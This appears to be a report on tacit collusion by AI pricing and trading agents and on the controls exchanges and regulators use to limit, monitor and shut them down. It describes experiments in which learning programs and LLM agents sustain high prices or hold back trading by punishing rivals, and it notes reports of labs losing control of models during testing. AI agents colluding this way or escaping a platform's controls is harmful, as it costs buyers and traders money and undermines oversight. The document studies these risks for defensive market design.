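The classic experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each used a simple learning method called *Q-learning* to set its price. A Q-learning program keeps a table of what it expects each price to earn in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round the program updated one entry:

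new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

In the main experiment, the learning speed α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually switched to whichever price had the highest estimate.

The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a single monopolist would earn from both products. Over 1,000 sessions, the two programs averaged 85%. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other lowered its own price in response. For example, when both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the second program dropped to about 1.54. Both usually returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money over time.

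Calvano and colleagues reserve the word collusion for high prices that programs sustain by punishing rivals who cut theirs. They discuss an older experiment in which prices also stayed high, although the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Those programs couldn't punish anyone, so they had probably just failed to learn which prices were most profitable. A platform that sees high prices needs to know whether collusion or poor learning is the cause, because rewarding price cuts makes collusion less attractive but may not change the behavior of a program that has learned badly.

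The programs' profits fell gradually as the discount factor δ fell. The decline began well before δ reached the theoretical threshold, which was about 0.4 in this market, and at δ = 0.35 profits were down to 16% on the scale. A rule that raises the threshold might therefore lower prices even among agents whose discount factors stay above it.

### Language models

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge and, with typical settings, took about 850,000 rounds to settle, whereas language models start with a great deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market as the Q-learning programs for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions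 did not mention collusion or tell them that the competitor was a machine.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability, and the second reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they concentrated on rather than what information they had.

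Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' notes. When they rewound past sessions and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such thoughts can raise prices, but weaker evidence that they were the main cause in the original runs, where only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The main result held when demand was noisy, when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent, and when they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

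Several experiments in 2026 varied the agents:

- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high and that differences between agents generally weakened this. A difference in model size alone did not, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one to follow it.
- *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) refined the agents' prompts automatically. Ordinary agents' prices were unstable, and collusion appeared only on average. Agents with refined prompts held steady prices, and continued to do so in markets they had not met before.

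The second result is worrying for a platform because agent developers have good reason to refine prompts in this way. A developer who tests thousands of prompts in simulation and keeps the most profitable could unintentionally sell customers an agent that is already able to collude.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language-model firms sold several products. The firms remembered earlier rounds but could not talk to each other, and they ended up dividing the products between them. Two agents on a prediction market could similarly split hundreds of obscure contracts, with each agent quoting wide spreads on its own half. Staff who examined one contract at a time would see a single market maker and nothing suspicious.

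### Traders who hold back

Traders can collude by limiting how much they trade, which is less obvious than charging a high price. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe simulations by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which learning programs had private information about an asset's value and chose how much to trade. A large order earns more at the current price but also moves the price, which reveals the trader's information. If every informed trader holds back, the price stays wrong for longer and all of them earn more at other investors' expense.

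The programs learned to trade cautiously even though they could only infer each other's trades from price movements. Hadfield and Koh attribute this to a flaw in how the programs learned. Suppose a program tries a large order, and unrelated trading happens to move the price against it. The program lowers its estimate of large orders and stops placing them, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. If this happens to every program, they all trade cautiously. Abada and Lambin found that forcing programs to keep experimenting moved prices towards the competitive level, which is consistent with this explanation.

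A platform cannot make its customers' agents experiment, and it would find this kind of collusion hard to detect. Spreads might look normal, and the only sign would be prices that take too long to reflect news.

### Few, similar agents and long training

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) rejects the objection that laboratory markets are nothing like real ones. According to this objection, the agents may only be exploiting the structure of a simple game, and collusion may not survive among many firms or in changing conditions.

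Agents collude less successfully when there are more of them. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, profits fell from 85% on their scale with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs still colluded more successfully than people, who rarely managed it in groups of three in early laboratory studies and almost never in groups of four or more. A popular contract may have dozens of market makers, and collusion there seems unlikely. But platforms mostly pay for liquidity where it is scarce, and a neglected contract may have only one or two agents quoting on it, so the laboratory experiments are a fair model of those contracts.

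Agents are also often similar in practice. Every agent on DX Terminal Pro ran on the same model, and customers who choose their own model will mostly pick from a few leading ones. Differences in circumstances don't reliably prevent collusion. When Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's costs to a quarter of the other's, the profit measure fell only from 85% to 71%. Random changes in demand reduced it to between 70% and 80%.

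The best objection to the early experiments, that they needed too much training, is now fairly weak. At one price change a minute, 850,000 rounds of training would take more than a year and a half, which is longer than any shop would wait. On an exchange where agents can change their quotes every second, it would take ten days, though the market would have to stay much the same throughout. The language models needed no training in the market.

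The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Earlier research reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had just been better at judging demand, a single adopter should have gained too. The paper also describes research in which prices rose for every seller when only some had faster pricing technology, so mixing fast agents with slower human traders does not guarantee competition. None of this research shows language models colluding on a live exchange. Petrol stations also have fixed neighbours, whereas anyone with an account can start quoting on a contract.

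In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to Britain's financial system, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In October 2025 he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Two weeks after Hall's 2026 warning, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The Bank's committee also considered what happens when many agents react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

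Collusion and herding need partly different remedies. Attracting more agents makes collusion harder, but if the newcomers run on the same model as the others, they may all leave the market at the same moment, so a platform gains more from ten different agents than from a hundred copies of one.

### Rewarding whoever cuts the price

The guaranteed second round in the earlier example is a simple form of a rule that economists have tested. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied a marketplace that shows buyers more of the sellers who cut their prices. In theory, such rules can help buyers even if the sellers are extremely patient. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, favouring whoever was cheapest at the moment was not always enough, so the platform sometimes had to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

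A rule that takes past prices into account can make undercutting more profitable than colluding. If an agent that undercuts keeps all the trade for as long as it keeps its price down, undercutting is worth 100/(1 − δ), twice as much as colluding, however patient the agents are. But this alone would give one agent a monopoly at a price barely below the old one, so the platform also needs to let a rival take over by offering a substantially lower price, and to withdraw the protection if the agent raises its price again. The rule can also make buyers pay slightly more, since the platform may send them to the protected seller when another is cheaper.

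The first-come, first-served queue that many exchanges use for orders at the same price is a version of this rule. Suppose agents A and B both bid 45 cents for a contract, and A raises its bid to 46. If B matches it, B stands behind A in the queue, and sellers trade with A until its order is filled. If bids must be in whole cents, B can get ahead only by bidding 47. If the exchange allowed bids in hundredths of a cent, B could get ahead by bidding 46.01, and A would gain very little from moving first. A larger minimum price step therefore protects whoever improves the price. It also prevents the spread from being narrower than one step, so an exchange should not make it very large.

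A platform that steers buyers can also misuse that power. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) examines a marketplace where the platform and its sellers separately exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping agents. The platform and sellers don't need to coordinate, because they don't compete with each other. The platform gained modestly but destroyed considerably more value than it gained, and even the sellers' profits fell. One remedy the paper considers is to stop a single company from running the marketplace, the ranking and its own shopping agents at once.

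### First-price and second-price auctions

Some platforms have agents bid for goods, jobs or advertising space. In a *first-price* auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a *second-price* auction it pays the highest losing bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that Q-learning programs bidding repeatedly against each other learned to keep their bids low in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. Fish and colleagues found that language models also bid low in first-price auctions, without the long training the Q-learning programs needed.

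Suppose two agents each value an item at $100 and one of them bids $10. In a first-price auction, the other's best reply is to bid $11 and make $89. Each agent has reason to bid just above its rival, so after experimenting with other bids, the two can easily return to low ones. In a second-price auction, a bid of $11 and a bid of $100 both win the item for $10. The $100 bid costs no more and also beats higher rival bids, so an agent can learn to make it without working out its rival's strategy.

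Collusive deals are easier to sustain in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. Suppose two agents bidding for items worth $100 agree to take turns, with one bidding $100 and the other nothing. The winner pays nothing, and the loser has no reason to cheat, because it would have to bid more than $100 to win and would then pay $100 for an item worth $100. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner must bid close to zero to make the deal worthwhile, so the other can cheat by bidding a dollar more. Second-price auctions are therefore better when agents have separate owners and cannot communicate, but riskier when agents can message each other or may secretly share an owner.

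### What agents can see

An agent can punish a rival for undercutting only if it notices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends limiting free-form messages between agents and using sealed bids, so that no agent sees the others' bids until all are in. Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively when they could not remember earlier rounds. A platform can control what information an agent receives, even though it can't erase the agent's memory.

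Hiding everything could backfire, though. In Chiu and colleagues' job market, agents undercut each other more when the platform revealed the winning prices. Agents can use those prices to see how low they must go to win, but publishing names as well would show them whom to punish. It therefore makes sense to publish prices and amounts but not the accounts behind them. This is difficult on Polymarket, where anyone can follow a wallet's trades on the blockchain. Hiding accounts also achieves nothing if there are only two agents, because each knows that any quote it didn't place belongs to the other. And in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, traders colluded even though they could see only prices.

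Executing orders in batches works like a sealed-bid auction if the platform keeps the orders hidden until each batch ends. But batches repeat, and agents that see the results of one can retaliate in the next, so batching alone does not remove the conditions for collusion.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue more generally for changing the rules, because training agents to behave well may not be enough if the market rewards bad behaviour. They argue that designers should write a market's matching rules in precise mathematical form. In their version, buy and sell orders react like chemicals to produce trades, and a better offer blocks a worse one from reacting. They suggest that, compared with the usual continuous order book, batches reduce the race for speed but make prices adjust less smoothly.

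The paper is a proposal and offers no experiment or theorem showing that either design prevents collusion. It mentions collusion only in a list of possible failures. Most usefully for a platform, it distinguishes two kinds of market property. Some follow directly from the rules, and a computer could check them, such as that the exchange never leaves a buyer at 50 cents and a seller at 49 unmatched, or that it always respects the queue. Others, including the width of the spread, also depend on what agents do. No proof about the matching rules alone can rule out collusion, so a platform still has to test its market with agents in it. Inverso and colleagues rightly add that simulations cover only a sample of what could happen.

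### When a reward pays agents to collude

A liquidity reward can make collusion more profitable. Because Polymarket's reward pool is fixed, makers as a group earn the same amount whether they quote well or badly. In the earlier example, the pool was $1,000 and the maximum distance from the midpoint was 3 cents. If agents A and B each quote 1,000 contracts on both sides at 2.5 cents from the midpoint, each scores only 28 but still gets $500.

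Suppose A moves to one cent. Its score rises to 444 and its reward for the day to $941. B then does the same, and from the next day each gets $500 again, but with a narrower spread. If quoting at one cent lowers each agent's earnings by $100 a day, A gains $341 on the first day and loses $100 each day after. Collusion can last if δ is at least 0.77 a day, a threshold easily met by an agent that values next week's earnings.

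The target score suggested earlier changes this. If the full pool requires a combined score of 600, two agents quoting at 2.5 cents get $46 each. At one cent they get $500 each, which leaves each agent $354 a day better off after the $100 cost. Wide quotes are then not worthwhile, however patient the agents are. The agents could still stop narrowing their quotes at about 1.4 cents, where their combined score just reaches 600. The platform should therefore set the target at the level of liquidity it wants, because colluding agents have little reason to offer more.

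Other details of a programme can also help agents collude. A published maximum spread, which European venues must set, gives every agent an obvious spread to settle on. In Polymarket's programme for perpetual futures, the 25% cap on maker volume reduces what a large agent gains by taking trade from its rivals, and the 1% minimum discourages newcomers who might disrupt collusion.

If one sentence in a prompt can move prices, a sentence in the platform's API guide or MCP tool descriptions might too, since agents also read these. A platform should leave out phrases about protecting margins or avoiding price wars. It could also ask owners to instruct their agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices responded to a simple instruction of this kind, but the platform usually can't see whether an owner has included it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*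 (2026) suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' instructions and written reasoning as well as their prices.

### Testing for collusion before launch

A platform can adapt Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut to its own simulation. Staff would let two to four agents quote until their spreads settle, then make one quote a narrower spread for a few rounds. If the others narrow theirs sharply and all the agents later drift back to the old spread, they are probably punishing the cut. If the others don't react at all, the wide spread is more likely to come from poor learning. Staff should repeat the test with different models and many versions of the prompt, because prices differed greatly between the two prompts in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

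Staff also need an estimate of the competitive spread. Carla, for example, broke even at a spread of 20 cents when two traders in 100 were informed. If agents in the same market settle at 60 cents, the risk of dealing with informed traders explains only a third of that spread. The rest might cover fees or the cost of running the agents, so staff should subtract those before concluding that the agents are colluding.

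Once the market is live, the platform can track how spreads change when another maker starts quoting on a contract and when it later leaves. A single case proves little, because makers choose when to come and go, often in response to news. But if spreads narrow each time a newcomer arrives and return to exactly the old level each time it leaves, across many contracts and on quiet days, staff have good reason to try a different rule on some of those contracts and compare the results.

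## Admitting, limiting and stopping agents

Good rewards and market rules do little about a malfunctioning agent. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, switched on faulty software for sending stock orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Nobody wanted those trades, so a better reward would not have prevented them. Knight needed limits that blocked the orders and a quick way to switch the software off.

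European law divides this work between the trading firm and the venue. Article 17 of MiFID II covers firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides such things as when to trade, at what price or how much, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent easily fits that definition. RTS 6, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), gives the details. Article 48 covers the venue, with details in RTS 7 and RTS 9.

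| Step | What the venue must do | What the trading firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Check each firm before admitting it and reassess it every year | Tell its own regulator and the venue's regulator that it trades by algorithm |
| Testing | Provide somewhere to test, and make firms certify that they have tested | Test before each launch or substantial update |
| Labels | Be able to tell which algorithm and which person started each order | Label its orders accordingly |
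| Limits | Cap message rates, block orders that are too large or wrongly priced, and calculate each firm's ratio of orders to trades | Set its own caps on price, size and messages |
| Surveillance | Look for market abuse and report suspicions | Do the same for its own and its clients' orders |
| Halts | Pause or restrict trading when prices move sharply | Make sure its algorithms still work in stressed markets |
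| Shutdown | Suspend a firm's access and cancel its orders | Cancel any or all of its own orders at once |

### Finding out who is behind the agent

A European exchange deals with its *members*, the firms it allows to connect. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires the exchange to set conditions for members' systems and staff and check each applicant against them. Some members let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the member's name, which is called *direct electronic access*. The member must vet these clients, limit their trading and take responsibility for their orders. The exchange must be able to stop one client's orders without stopping the member's other business.

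AI agents add a second identity to check. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a British review that distinguishes the digital identity of the person who grants authority from an "Agent ID", which would show who is acting, on whose behalf and with what authority. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity. Private companies are starting to write their own standards, and the review warns that these may not work together.

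If Ana runs three agents through one API key and one of them goes wrong, the platform's staff can see only that the orders came from her key, so they have to stop all three. A separate key for each agent would let them stop just one. An agent's key is also the best place to record what Ana has authorised it to do. She might write in the agent's prompt that it may trade only ether, in orders of up to $500, until the end of December, but the agent could misread or ignore this. If she puts the same restrictions on the key, the platform will reject any order that breaks them.

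### Testing the software

RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it. Someone chosen by senior management must approve the launch, and the firm must start with limits on the number of products and venues, the size of orders and the positions the algorithm can build up. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. The exchange has to provide a test environment, and its members must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing disorder.

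This approach suits software that does the same thing every time, but a language model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. In Nandi and colleagues' simulation, Claude traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, so a tester who ran one session would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. If an agent makes a mistake in only one session out of 100, a tester needs 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

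Firms must also test again after a "substantial update", but it is hard to say what counts as one. A model provider may replace the model behind its API without the trading firm changing any of its own code. Because RTS 6 makes the firm fully responsible for its legal duties even when it buys the software from someone else, the safest reading is that the firm has to test again. It could avoid unexpected changes by using a fixed version of the model. Prompt changes need the same care, because a seemingly minor edit can in effect create a different trader. When DX Terminal Pro's developers moved a single sentence of the prompt, the agents' reasoning mentioned fees far more often.

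### Labelling its orders

Under Article 48, a firm must label its orders so that the exchange can tell whether an algorithm generated them, which algorithm it was and who started it. Other traders don't see these labels, but regulators can ask for them. If a firm runs 20 algorithms and one begins sending faulty orders, the exchange can tell the firm which one to stop.

The label identifies the firm's algorithm but not the AI model inside it. If 50 firms run agents on the same model, the exchange sees 50 unrelated codes and may not know why the agents all started selling in the same minute. DX Terminal Pro's operator knew that all its agents used one model, so it could at least explain why so many of them had bought the same token at once.

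A platform could ask owners to add the model's name and version to the label. It couldn't check every answer, and some owners would forget to update theirs. But most owners have little reason to lie, and even an incomplete record would help staff find a fault that affected one version of one model.

### Limiting orders and messages

RTS 6 requires four basic checks before an order leaves the firm: a permitted price range, a maximum value, a maximum quantity and a maximum number of messages. In an earlier example, an agent sold 1,000 tokens when its owner meant to sell ten. At $100 a token, a maximum order value of $2,000 would have blocked the sale.

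The exchange makes similar checks on price, value and quantity, but its limits have to be high enough for its largest customers' orders. A $100,000 order may be routine for the exchange but disastrous for the person whose agent sent it. The firm closest to the customer is therefore best placed to set a limit that protects the customer, while the exchange can judge how large an order its market can absorb.

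An agent can also do damage with small orders. Suppose it misreads the confirmation of a $500 purchase as a failure and keeps retrying until it runs out of money. Every order is below the $2,000 limit. RTS 6 deals with this by making firms limit how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches it off and waits for staff to restart it. A repeat limit of five would hold the unwanted purchases to $2,500.

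Too many messages can slow down or crash an exchange even if none of them leads to a trade. RTS 7 requires exchanges to limit the number of orders each member can send per second, and to have capacity for at least twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the past five years. RTS 9, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), adds a limit on how many orders a member may send for each trade it makes. The exchange works out the ratio separately for each member and each product:

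orders ÷ trades − 1.

An agent that sends 50,000 orders and makes 400 trades therefore has a ratio of 50,000/400 − 1 = 124. RTS 9 counts changes and cancellations as orders too, so the agent could reach 50,000 by placing 25,200 orders, trading on 400 of them and cancelling the other 24,800. Over an eight-hour day, this is fewer than two messages a second, so a speed limit probably wouldn't stop the agent.

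Each exchange sets its own maximum ratio. If the maximum were 100, the agent would be over the limit, but it could bring its ratio down to exactly 100 by sending 96 more one-share orders that all trade. RTS 9 prevents this by also calculating the ratio by volume. If the original messages were all for 100 shares, the 96 extra trades would lower the volume ratio only from 124 to 123.7. A member breaks the rule if it exceeds either limit.

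The ratio can conflict with a liquidity reward. Suppose a platform pays an agent to quote on an obscure contract, and the agent updates its buying and selling prices once a minute for 24 hours, sending 2,880 messages. If only ten trades result, its ratio is 287, even though it did what the platform paid for. A platform should therefore allow a higher ratio in quiet markets. A low ratio also doesn't prove that trading is genuine, because a wash trader whose orders all trade has a ratio of zero.

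### Watching for abuse and reporting it

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges and brokers to look for insider dealing and manipulation. If they reasonably suspect either, they must send the regulator a *suspicious transaction and order report* without delay. The duty covers cancelled orders, which matters because spoofers place orders they intend to cancel. The EU's crypto law, MiCA, imposes a similar duty on businesses that arrange or carry out trades in tokens.

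Suppose Ben's agent places several large orders to sell a share, buys a small amount as the price dips, and cancels the large orders seconds later. Surveillance software flags the pattern. An analyst then checks how often it has happened and whether news could explain the cancellations. If the suspicion still seems reasonable, the exchange reports it, and doesn't have to prove that Ben intended anything. If the exchange decides not to report, it must keep a record of its reasons for five years.

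The exchange must not tell Ben that it has reported him. This complicates the earlier idea of sending an owner a list of suspicious trades and seeing whether they leave the agent running. An automatic notice of a blocked self-trade is unlikely to tip Ben off if every customer gets the same one, but a personal message from the analyst investigating him could.

An exchange sees all its customers' orders but nothing that happens elsewhere, while a broker can follow its own customers across several markets. If Ben's agent pushes down a token's price on one exchange to profit from a contract that trades on another, both exchanges may notice nothing odd. The regulator can connect the activity on the two exchanges, but only if someone reports at least one side of it.

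AI agents could also produce new forms of abuse. Mondaq describes a report on future risks by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main financial regulator, which warns that current surveillance systems may miss manipulation that emerges unintentionally when several agents interact. For example, two agents that have learned not to undercut each other may have different owners, no shared money and ordinary orders. Alerts that cover one account at a time will miss them, so the platform also needs alerts that cover a whole contract, such as one for a spread that stays wide after the risk has passed.

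The FCA is considering using agents for its own casework. In a draft speech for a City of London dinner on 22 October 2026, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said agents could review cases, combine intelligence and point out gaps, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Human specialists would still judge whether AI had manipulated a market.

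### Halting the market

Sometimes stopping one agent isn't enough. Article 48 requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply in a short time. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/790* (2024) extended this requirement to emergencies and required exchanges to publish the principles behind their main settings. It also ensured that regulators could step in if an exchange failed to halt a disorderly market.

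ESMA has drafted RTS 7a to replace RTS 7 and carry out these changes. CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* explains that exchanges would have to set up *circuit breakers*, such as trading halts or limits on how far a price can move, and follow common principles when choosing their settings. The 2017 version of RTS 7 was still in force in September 2026.

Suppose an exchange pauses trading for five minutes whenever a token falls 10% in a minute. People can use the time to find out whether the news behind the fall is true. Agents can do the same, but those that share a model may all reach the same conclusion and try to sell the moment trading resumes. Reopening by executing orders together in a single batch gives buyers time to respond and removes the advantage of being first.

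Agents also have to recognise a halt. A badly built agent might treat each rejected order as a temporary error and resend it every second, so the exchange should keep its message limits in place during the halt.

A halt on one exchange does little if the same token still trades on 20 others. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes remarks on agentic trading about limiting or stopping trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. This would be difficult for crypto, which trades around the clock in many countries with no single regulator over them all.

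### Shutting an agent down

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its outstanding orders on every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. According to ESMA (2017), the firm doesn't have to connect all its systems so that a single button cancels everything.

The exchange needs its own way to cancel a member's orders because the member's may fail. Under RTS 7, the exchange must be able to cancel them when a technical problem prevents the member from doing so, when the order book contains duplicates sent by mistake, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member.

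Ana should disable her agent's API key before she cancels its orders, because the agent may place new ones while the key still works. She should then check that no orders remain. She should also save the agent's logs before restarting it, or she may never find out what went wrong.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. If the agent has already bought 1,000 tokens at $100 each, Ana still owns them, and she loses $10,000 if the price falls by 10%. The platform could offer to sell everything automatically, but in a thin market the sale might push the price down. It is better to let owners choose in advance between keeping what the agent has bought and selling it gradually.

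The platform should be able to shut an agent down without relying on the agent itself. If the only way to cancel orders is to ask the agent to use a "cancel all" tool, the owner is relying on the software that has just gone wrong. *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* (Lyon, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet had all recently lost control of advanced models during testing. Those incidents didn't happen on an exchange, but they are a good reason to give the platform its own off switch.

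Gemini's API has a partial safeguard. A customer can require the agent to send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the exchange cancels any open orders if none arrives for 30 seconds. This protects an owner whose computer crashes, but it doesn't help if the agent keeps sending the signal while making terrible trades.

### What Britain is changing

Britain kept its own copies of the EU standards when it left the EU and is now rewriting some of them. In July 2026 the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposed changes to the rules for share trading, including guidance on what exchanges should do during an outage. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) reports that the proposals would move provisions of the British RTS 7 into the FCA's rulebook and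 abolish the British RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027. Until then, exchanges have to follow the existing text.

Regulators of trading firms have concentrated on enforcing existing rules. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how firms that trade with their own money comply with the British RTS 6. The review added no rules, but Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* advises firms to expect continued scrutiny. Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) reports that ESMA published a briefing for supervisors on Article 17 and RTS 6 in February 2026. Both documents concern regulated firms, and neither changes who must follow the rules.

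### How the United States does it

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, puts the main duty on the broker. Any broker that gives customers access to a stock exchange must block orders that would take a customer over a set credit limit, that look wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paid $12 million.

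The duty belongs to the broker, so it applies whether the customer is a hedge fund or a private person with a chatbot. In this respect the American rule suits AI agents better than Article 17 does. But the broker only has to catch bad orders, and nobody has to test a private customer's agent before it starts trading.

For derivatives exchanges, including licensed prediction markets, the CFTC relies on three principles it adopted in 2020. An exchange must have rules to prevent and deal with disruptions from electronic trading, run its own checks on every electronic order before the order can trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The CFTC lets each exchange choose the limits. In 2020 it also withdrew an earlier, stricter proposal, Regulation AT, which would have required some algorithmic traders to register.

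"Every electronic order" includes orders from a Public user's agent on Kalshi, so Kalshi cannot exempt agents from its checks. But the principles contain no numbers like those in RTS 6 and RTS 7, so Kalshi can choose limits that would hardly ever stop an agent.

### India's rules for private traders

In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, published a framework for private investors who trade by algorithm. After delays, it required all brokers to comply by April 2026. Of the rules compared here, SEBI's come closest to fitting a person who connects an AI agent to a trading account.

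Brokers must get an exchange's permission for the algorithms they offer. Every algorithmic order sent through an API carries an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange must be able to shut off all orders with a given identifier. Customers connect from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved, using a key issued to them alone. A company that supplies algorithms must register with the exchange and work through a broker, who is responsible for it.

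People who write their own algorithms need to register only those that exceed a speed limit, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders per second. The agent with a ratio of 124 would average about 2.2 messages per second over India's 6.25-hour trading day. Its owner would not normally have to register it, but its orders would still carry an identifier.

SEBI calls an algorithm a white box if users can see and reproduce its logic, and a black box if they can't. Anyone who supplies a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a report on each algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A language model is a black box in any ordinary sense of the term. It is less clear whether each update from the model provider counts as a change of logic. Suppliers may have to register their algorithms again every few weeks if it does, but could otherwise switch to a model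 that trades quite differently without telling anyone.

The framework has two other weaknesses. A speed limit catches agents that could overload an exchange, but not a slow agent that steadily loses its owner's savings. And an agent that runs on a model provider's servers may not have a fixed internet address, so some of the easiest agents to set up will be hard to connect legally. Even so, the framework shows that a regulator can identify private agents and give an exchange the power to stop them without requiring every owner to become a regulated firm.

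### Separate accounts on crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges have a simpler way to limit the damage an agent can do. Bybit offers AI Sub-Accounts, and Bitget offers a separate account for an agent, as does the broker Robinhood. The owner can give the agent some money to trade with and keep the rest out of its reach.

Suppose Ana has $50,000 on an exchange and moves $2,000 into an agent's account. If the agent goes wrong, she should lose no more than $2,000. But this limit holds only if the agent can't withdraw money, move more in from the main account or run up a debt that the main account must repay. A customer should check each of these before relying on the limit, because an account can appear under its own name and still share a balance with the main account.

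Borrowing makes the arrangement less safe for everyone else. If the exchange lets Ana's agent trade with ten times its $2,000 balance, the agent can buy $20,000 of tokens. A 10% fall wipes out the balance, and the exchange sells the tokens to recover its loan. Ana loses only $2,000, but if a thousand customers have agents in the same position, the exchange has to sell $20 million of tokens into a falling market.

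Separate accounts can also help an exchange identify agents, so that it can monitor them as a group, compare them with human traders and pause them all if a popular model develops a fault. The exchange will still miss some agents, because a customer can usually connect one to an ordinary account with an ordinary API key. A platform could encourage people to use agent accounts by paying agent rewards only to those accounts.

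| Control | Does it protect the agent's owner? | Does it protect other traders? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account with a small balance | Yes, by capping the loss | Only a little, especially if the agent can borrow |
| Key that cannot withdraw money | Yes, against theft | No |
| Maximum order size | Yes, if it suits the owner's means | Yes, if it suits the market's depth |
| Message limit and order-to-trade ratio | Hardly | Yes, by keeping the exchange running |
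| Labels and surveillance | Hardly | Yes |
| Trading halt | Sometimes, but it can also stop them selling | Yes |
| Kill switch | Yes, though past trades remain | Yes |

Exchanges have a commercial reason to provide controls that protect owners, because people will not connect an agent to an account it can empty. Exchanges have less reason to limit messages or look for manipulation, especially if an agent's trading earns them fees. Those controls are therefore more likely to need a legal requirement.

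### When there is no firm behind the agent

Article 17 does not normally apply to a private person who trades their own money through a broker's app. It does apply if they become a member of the exchange, get direct electronic access or use specialised high-speed trading methods, but few owners of AI agents will do any of these. Ana can therefore run an agent on a European share-trading app without testing it, watching it or having a kill switch. The exchange still checks her orders, and her broker still has to report suspicious trading, but her orders reach the exchange without any of the steps that RTS 6 expects a firm to take first.

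The gap is wider in crypto. MiCA requires trading platforms to have resilient systems, reject orders that are too large or clearly wrong, and detect market abuse. It has no equivalent of Article 17, so even a professional crypto firm doesn't have to test its algorithms the way RTS 6 requires.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to Pinsent Masons. She was also concerned about how people give an agent permission for many transactions at once.

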